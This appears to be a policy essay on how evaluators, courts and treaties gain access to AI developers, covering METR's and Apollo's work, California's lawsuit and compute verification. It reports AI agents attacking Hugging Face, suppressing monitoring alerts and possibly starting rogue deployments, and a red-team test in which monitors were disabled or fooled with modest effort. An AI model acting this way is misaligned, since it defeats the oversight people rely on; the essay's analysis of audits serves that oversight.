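On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor who asks for the full test records depends on the company's willingness to hand them over. But a company that has publicly promised an audit will find it harder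 to explain why it never had one, and a state might argue that the broken promise misled consumers.

### Can a lawsuit open the records?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is making an argument of that kind in a lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

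California first tried to get the evidence without suing, by serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times in testing but has not answered detailed questions about these cases. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It complains that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations.

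A civil suit gives the state stronger tools than a letter. Each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. This could reveal who saw the warning signs and when, which no test of a model can do. But lawsuits are slow and deal with past conduct. A judge may keep the evidence sealed, and a settlement could end the case before anyone else sees it. The court would also decide only whether OpenAI broke California law, not whether its next model is safe.

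The suit could also make developers less open, since Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. But a company that stays silent risks having outsiders discover the incident first, as Reuters notes has already happened in the industry. Courts and regulators could encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for what a company reported promptly and increasing them for what it hid.

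| Instrument | What opens access | Who looks, and at what | Cost of refusing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An alert, insufficient information or a suspected systemic risk | AI Office or its experts; up to employee-level access | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force; information requests only, as far as is known |
| RAISE Act | A duty to publish plans and report incidents | State officials; plans and reports | Up to $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
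| White House Accord | The company's promise | An external auditor; what the company agrees to show | No legal penalty | Signed |
| California's suit | Alleged violations of state law | The state's lawyers; documents and testimony | Court sanctions | Filed; allegations untested |

### Alerts or regular audits?

Evaluators who respond to alerts go where somebody has already seen a danger, while scheduled audits also cover companies that nobody suspects. Suppose that 30 of 100 models are dangerous, that an evaluation detects 70 per cent of the dangerous ones, and that alerts single out 20 of the dangerous models and 5 harmless ones.

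| Policy | Evaluations | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate after an alert | 25 | 14 | 16 |
| Evaluate every model | 100 | 21 | 9 |

Evaluations prompted by alerts find a dangerous model more than half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time when the AI Office evaluates every model. This matters because the office is small. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But relying on alerts leaves 16 dangerous models in use.

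Audits at fixed intervals miss changes in models between visits. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in the year between two audits. An annual audit is therefore a poor way to establish what a company's newest model can do. It is much better for checking things that change slowly or leave a record, such as who can use the unfiltered model, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and whether the published test results match the originals. Like the missile inspections under New START, an annual audit also implies no accusation.

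Yearly audits and urgent evaluations work best together. Auditors who visit every year learn how a company stores its records and runs its models, so an urgent evaluation can start in days instead of weeks. They may also notice the problem that leads to an alert. Capability tests should still follow each major release, and some audits should be unannounced.

### Objections to letting outsiders in

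Developers worry first about their trade secrets. The weights of a leading model may have cost billions to produce, and an evaluator might later work for a competitor. The EU rules require experts to keep what they learn confidential and to maintain proper security, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't. The Commission must also limit its demands to what the evaluation needs. In Heron's case, the experts needed to retrain the model and read the records, and they could do both on Brackwater's servers without taking a copy of the weights. Most of the conflict disappears if the evaluators first state exactly what they want to find out, as with managed access at a chemical plant.

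A more serious danger is that an evaluation itself causes harm. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet because of a configuration error at Irregular, the outside firm that was testing it. The EU's power to switch off a developer's logs adds to the risk, because the developer might need those logs to notice an evaluator misusing the model. A sensible compromise would be for the Commission to keep its own complete log and let the developer's security staff see the relevant part if something goes wrong. Test environments should also have no route to the internet unless the test requires one, and someone other than the evaluator should check this.

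For smaller firms the main problem is cost. An audit that costs 2 million euros would be a trivial expense for Brackwater, but 4 per cent of turnover for a company with sales of 50 million. The maximum fine of 15 million would be 30 per cent. Concentrating on the few developers of the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI urged in July, would partly solve this, since few small firms can afford to train such models. But exempting every small firm would be a mistake, because one of them might cheaply build a dangerous model on top of somebody else's. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do and help small firms pay for the audit.

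Auditors may be weak under any of these laws and agreements. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In the EU, the Commission chooses the experts and considers any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but may count against the most knowledgeable experts, because much of the experience of testing unreleased models comes from working for developers. The European Commission's AI Office has published a workshop report on this problem, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

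Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, objected to the scientific panel's nationality quotas, under which each member state has at least one expert and 48 of the 60 experts must come from the EU or four neighbouring countries. He doubted that every small country had a suitable specialist, and wanted more people with first-hand experience of testing advanced models. The quotas may well make the panel slower to recognise a technical danger, but they do less harm to the evaluation that follows, because the Commission can appoint experts from outside the panel.

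Uuk describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, since the most demanding duties now depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission could start by testing the evaluators, as the OPCW tests its laboratories. The AI Office could give applicants two models, identical except for a hidden ability its staff had added to one, and appoint only those who could tell which model had it.

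## What access have outside evaluators had in practice?

As far as is known, outside evaluators have so far gained access to AI companies by invitation, not under any of these laws. The companies set most of the terms. Most evaluators have tested a finished model shortly before its release. In 2026 a few went further and studied models that companies used only internally, the records of an incident, or the training of new models.

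### The usual terms for testing a new model

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's standard terms for outside assessors. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the published contract excerpts, confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, anything the assessor had discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract itself, so an evaluator who signed could not freely tell readers what limits it had worked under. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

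METR, a nonprofit that studies severe risks from AI, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR received the final version, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning). METR (2026) warned readers at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during experiments that used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

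Testing of this kind was never likely to prevent that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons for starting earlier. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo, which looks for deception by AI models, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the deeper kind of evaluation itself. The argument still seems right, because a test of the finished model cannot show whether anyone was monitoring the company's own AI agents.

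### An assessment without an incident

For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access in February and March to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used the models. They did so under agreements that the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate, not in response to an accusation or an accident.

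METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down.

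One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find the monitors very difficult to beat, because these models have to reason in writing about hard tasks. METR could hardly have learned this by querying a model from outside.

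Other parts of the assessment relied more on what the companies told METR. Its list of incidents came partly from companies' private reports, so a company that overlooked or withheld an incident would have looked safer than it was. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

The exercise resembled routine monitoring more than an investigation. All four companies took part, so none had to explain why METR had singled it out. METR designed the assessment to be repeatable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it updated answers to the first-round questionnaire. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. No law requires any of the four companies to join a third exercise.

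### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site at the end of July. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. Each time the investigators reported a gap, OpenAI at least partly filled it, though it could have declined.

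The investigators had a narrow scope, with seven questions to answer about a period that OpenAI defined as 26 June to 13 July. They did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI also published its own report, which the three investigators did not see beforehand and did not check. Readers therefore got an outside account of the incident but no outside assessment of whether OpenAI had responded to it properly.

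The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and a copy of the messages that the agents had exchanged. If three people had shared the transcripts equally over six ten-hour days, they would have had about eight minutes for each, and the transcripts were extremely long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later remark that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.)

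METR took no fee, but it accepted free API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models. It spent about $400,000 of them, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI therefore supplied the records and most of the resources used to analyse them. This is hard to avoid when only the developer holds the data and it must be analysed within days, but it gave OpenAI some control over the pace of the work.

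The parties agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers cannot check all of the evidence, so accepting the conclusions depends partly on trusting the investigators.

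### The fear of not being invited back

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged another limit in a footnote. METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and a damaging report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that these concerns had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

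The trade-off can be put in the same way as Norvane's decision whether to share intelligence. Let G be the public benefit of printing a harsher paragraph, V the value of the next investigation, and Δ the amount by which the paragraph lowers the chance of an invitation. An evaluator who cares only about informing the public prints the paragraph if

G > ΔV

Suppose including a critical paragraph is worth 1 to the evaluator (G) and the next invitation is worth 5 (V). If the paragraph would cut the chance of an invitation from 80 to 50 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5, which is more than G, so the evaluator softens the wording. If the evaluator already had a right to the next investigation, the paragraph would not reduce the chance of access (Δ would be zero), and the evaluator would include it. A state may be less helpful to an IAEA inspector who writes a harsh report, but the safeguards agreement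 still obliges it to admit the next team.

Declining a fee does not solve this problem. METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and its progress report credits donors, so it can afford to lose OpenAI as a partner. But it cannot study unreleased models without access to them. An evaluator in this position is more credible when it criticises a company, because doing so might put its access at risk, and its praise deserves more caution. Wijk and colleagues called OpenAI "very forthcoming" and the investigation a strong precedent. The two extra visits support both claims, but the evaluators' incentives would also favour making them.

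None of this means the evaluators hid a finding. They disclosed the pressure when they could have left it out, and most company-approved reports include no such warning.

### From a pledge to four contracts

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a period, under agreed terms of access. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

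Anthropic already had some experience of the arrangement. METR's *Featured Research* lists a study of Anthropic's monitoring systems under 26 March 2026, more than five months before the pledge. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automating AI research, and on 22 September it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the company. These engagements are not the programme Anthropic promised, but they show that it could accommodate outsiders before it made the pledge.

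Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on 22 September OpenAI named four areas and seven principles for safety assessments, including time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. The company also linked the pilots to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

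**Apollo Research** is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions the team will ask about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' safety controls: whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The team can see relevant code, training data and records of training runs, and can query checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. This access is limited to agreed models, periods and claims.

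OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026). Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI selected and can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

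**Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. One of the models in the Hugging Face experiments was internal, so the public might not learn of a serious problem that Transluce found in a model like that one.

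**METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement on its scope.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI watch and debug its training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is the least audit-like of the four.

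| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Apollo and Transluce pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No particular incident | The attack in July 2026 | The pledges of September 2026 |
| Duration | February to March 2026 | Six days on site, in three visits | Four months; six weeks |
| Scope | Rogue deployments at four companies | Seven questions about a period set by OpenAI | Four questions about subversion; the quality of OpenAI's tests |
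| Materials | Internal models and information about their use | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Selected models, tests and records; training data for Apollo |
| Contact with staff | One researcher worked inside Anthropic | OpenAI staff answered questions | Mainly employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | None | None, but about $400,000 in credits | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing |
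| Publication | METR published its conclusions in May | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; the evaluators can explain their effect |

### How close is this to an employee's access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would. METR also wanted to analyse a developer's internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the METR assessment was "less expansive" than that proposal.

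Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed really allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though he welcomes the pilots as a first step with credible partners.

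OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims in question. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can request a formal company statement about something they learned informally.

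Both sides have a point. The assessors will see more than outsiders usually do, but they have been given less than Altman promised. Some limits are reasonable, because a company's Slack contains salaries, legal advice and private quarrels, and an evaluator studying one training run needs little of it. OpenAI could offer a form of managed access by letting Apollo search the channels about that run and having an outside lawyer remove privileged messages.

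The rule on conversations is harder to defend. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Suppose 4 of 200 employees know someone switched off a monitor. If Apollo interviewed 20 employees at random, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the four. If managers drew up the list and left the four off, Apollo would meet none of them. But if the four could come forward privately, and each had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, Apollo would have a 68 per cent chance of hearing from at least one.

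Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can still use the remark about the monitor to decide which log to request, as inspectors use a tip. If OpenAI will neither hand over the log nor confirm the remark, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm, and explain how this limits its conclusions. However, OpenAI can still redact supporting evidence, so readers may have to take the finding on trust.

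### The dispute over three dismissals

Employees' willingness to come forward depends partly on what has happened to others. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. He says the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration.

The three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer. In October, Koch (2026) had argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*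 that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not a neutral observer.

These accounts come mostly from one side, and they do not establish whether the dismissals were justified. A company may enforce reasonable rules on confidential information, even against an employee who breaks them for a good cause. The three also have obvious reasons to think badly of OpenAI. Balesni's account of the negotiations is still useful evidence because the published agreements match it.

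Whoever was right, an employee who knows about the monitor will notice that three colleagues worked with outside evaluators and then lost their jobs. If this lowers each of the four employees' chance of coming forward from 25 to 10 per cent, the chance that Apollo hears from at least one of them falls from 68 to 34 per cent. OpenAI could limit the damage by stating in writing what employees may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

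### Wider and longer, but easy to withdraw

Outside evaluators now get longer and broader access. Three people spent six days at OpenAI in the summer, a total of about 18 working days. Apollo's six people would spend roughly 500 working days over four months if they all worked full time, nearly thirty times as much. Evaluators who once received a finished model can now study training data, checkpoints and monitoring records. Goodfire's work on the inside of models falls under AL3, the deepest of the three levels of access described earlier.

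The evaluators' findings only partly explain why access widened. METR reported in May that small rogue deployments were plausible, but the pledges came in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. The attack probably did more to widen access than the report did. Competition also helped, since Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. The clearest case of a finding that widened access is a small one. The investigators complained that their data was incomplete, and they returned to OpenAI twice as a result.

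The access is hardly any harder to withdraw. Each pilot covers an agreed scope, OpenAI decides whether to extend it, and the details of Transluce's planned return in early 2027 are not final. The main change is that a refusal is more visible. In the contract excerpts of 2025, the terms themselves were secret, whereas Apollo and Transluce may tell the public what limits they worked under. Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. However, the committee is part of the same organisation, and OpenAI can still refuse access if it is willing to accept some bad publicity.

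A developer could make its promise firmer by signing a contract that sets the terms of the next investigation before the next incident. The contract could name the evaluators, set a deadline for their access, as the 2015 Iran deal did for inspectors, and guarantee them a minimum number of weeks. It should also require the company to preserve its transcripts and monitoring records from the moment it discovers an incident, because evidence can disappear while the two sides negotiate, as it did with North Korea's reactor fuel.

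## Could findings about AI support inspections between rival states?

No treaty gives one government the right to inspect another's AI developers or data centres. A government that suspects a rival of building something dangerous can watch from outside, ask questions or make threats. Most research on going further is about a hypothetical agreement to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Such a limit would give inspectors something physical to look for, because the largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment.

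### What can a rival learn from outside?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examined ten ways to detect an unauthorised training run or data centre. Five of them need no permission from the suspected state.

| Method | What it can reveal | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Large buildings, cooling units, waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
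| Power monitoring | The rough size of a cluster | Put the data centre inside a power station |
| Customs data | More chips than the declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Insiders | Undeclared sites, and what people do there | Keep the team small and secret |

Norvane used much the same methods to find the hall in the hillside. How well they work for AI depends heavily on the size of the site.

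Suppose Norvane and Kestria have agreed to limit training, and Kestria secretly runs a cluster of 200,000 accelerators. The cluster uses about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling. A site this large needs its own high-voltage connection, and nearly all the power it uses becomes heat, which Wasil and colleagues consider difficult to mask. Few sites in any country use this much power, so analysts could examine them one at a time. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would use only about 15 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

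Kestria could therefore split its cluster into 20 sites of 10,000 accelerators. This would improve Norvane's chance of finding at least one site. If analysts had a 20 per cent chance of noticing each small site, that chance would be 99 per cent. But they would also notice innocent sites. If Kestria had 2,000 ordinary sites with similar power use, and 5 per cent of them looked suspicious, Norvane would have a list of about 104 places, only four of which belonged to the hidden programme. A 4 per cent chance that a listed site belongs to the programme is a poor basis for an accusation, though it might justify a routine visit.

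Records of chip purchases could shorten the list, but they reveal less about a country that makes its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying China had ordered few of the most advanced American chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. A state can also rent accelerators abroad, though the United States made this harder for Chinese customers in November 2026. Satellite pictures of China would not show a Chinese training run in a third country, but the data centre's owner would have a record of the customer.

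Analysts also learn little from power use about what the accelerators are doing. A site drawing 300 megawatts could be training a forbidden model or answering questions from the users of a permitted one. Analysts can convert a good measurement of energy use into a rough estimate of total computation, which can show that a site is larger than the agreement allows, but Wasil and colleagues warn that this may work only for large violations. They might also try to recognise training from the pattern of power use over time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to deceive analysts, since it could disguise the pattern.

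An insider is therefore the only one of the five sources likely to know what Kestria is training. Kestria could stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews to get around this, but Kestria would first have to consent to them.

### What would inspectors do inside?

Inspectors with access to a chip factory could count the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and measure the floor space to work out the most chips the factory could make. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so there would be few factories to visit. At a data centre, inspectors could compare the chips' identifiers with a declared inventory, look for signs of tampering, and read any logs of what the chips had done. At a developer's offices, they could examine code and training records and interview staff.

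Each visit would leave Kestria some room to cheat. It could hide hardware, doctor the logs, or move the work to an organisation it had never registered as an AI developer. The logs are the weakest part of the inspection. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips designed to keep logs, and the advanced chips already in circulation have no such mechanisms.

Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that most of the technical checks they reviewed need years of research, but they remain hopeful because physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, engineers would like to build chips that report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, but anyone who extracted such a chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors could instead go to the data centre now, count the chips and install cameras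 to check that none are removed. This is the continuity of knowledge that the IAEA seeks for uranium, and it has the same limitation, because the cameras cover only chips that someone has already found.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and distributed training, in which several sites train one model together, makes any single building less important. They think monitoring may have to cover even fairly small data centres.

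Inspectors can count the chips and still not know what they are being used for. One way to check is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator logs its work and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Suppose the agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A forbidden run then takes about 690,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them, 144,000 are left, which is too few for a forbidden run that month but enough over five months. In a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, the same 2 per cent would be enough for four forbidden runs every month. Inspectors therefore need far more precise records to clear the large cluster, although it is much easier to find.

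Inspectors would check the register by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both governments trust not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order" and consider a cruder method more promising. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not Kestria's code, so the method works much like managed access.

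A finding that a model has dangerous capabilities would require a different kind of inspection. Norvane can test any model Kestria releases to the public, but not one that Kestria uses only in its own laboratories. To test that model, Norvane would have to be sure it had received the real one, and both sides would need to protect their secrets. Some chips already have a sealed area that runs only approved code, which could run Norvane's questions on Kestria's model without revealing either to the other side. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a government, and they add that a secure test would be of little use if the test itself were poor.

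### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that combines all these methods. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. The treaty would stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

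The draft gives intelligence a formal role. Intelligence services and domestic police would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, reports from owners, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The two leading powers would also keep their own means of checking each other, because neither would rely on the coalition alone. Once the chips were found, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.

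The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so the rule would stop a small owner from exceeding that limit alone. But 320 chips could reach it in three months. They would use about half a megawatt and cost about 10 million dollars at the prices Scher and colleagues give.

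Satellites would almost certainly miss a site that small. At these limits, the draft depends on tracking chips and on information from insiders, and a government that had kept a few hundred chips from before the agreement could easily violate it. Higher limits would be easier to verify, but they would permit more capable models, and the same amount of computation produces better models every year as methods improve. Scher and colleagues therefore chose low limits and would also restrict some research. They acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist.

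Restrictions on research are harder to verify than limits on chips, because ideas don't need cooling equipment that inspectors could detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks instead at the computing power researchers need to test their ideas and at the researchers themselves. Few people are able to advance the field, so inspectors could interview many of them. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which would probably make interviews less useful because fewer people would know what the machines were working on.

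Compute accounting requires trusted computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that pass between a data centre's clusters and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could then compare these raw records with the declared work. The method could help clear a known site of suspicion, but it would not help inspectors find undeclared computers at a hidden site.

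The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, combining short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Both ratings can be right, because counting racks is much easier than ruling out deception by a determined government. A second review, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), classifies ways to verify and enforce limits on hardware, but considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Those problems stopped more nuclear and chemical inspections than technical ones did.

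### Could a threat of sabotage replace inspection?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

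Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals. If the state succeeds, it may dominate them, and if it loses control of what it has built, they may suffer along with everyone else. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and go as far as bombing the data centre. A government that expects this gains little by racing, so it holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

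Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and a rival might not notice when a project reaches it. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since its staff can start again elsewhere. David Abecassis, who later helped write the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the idea needs changes before it meets the usual conditions for deterrence. These objections count strongly against the claim that deterrence already works, but less against the claim that governments may try sabotage anyway, which is plausible given Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria.

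The proposal suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency, including inspections, rather than rely on spying alone. Inspectors could help the state distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. The proposal compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which members allowed one another's unarmed aircraft to photograph their territory.

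But the easier sabotage is, the less an inspection can do to prevent it. Norvane's threshold for bombing Kestria was 50 per cent, because it considered a mistaken attack as bad as a missed programme. It might consider a covert cyberattack on an innocent data centre only a ninth as bad as a missed programme, which would lower the threshold to 10 per cent. If Norvane thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a programme, it would sabotage the data centre but not bomb Kestria. A clean result from inspectors who would detect 70 per cent of real programmes would lower that probability to 11 per cent, and Norvane would still go ahead. The inspectors would need a detection rate of about 74 per cent to prevent the sabotage.

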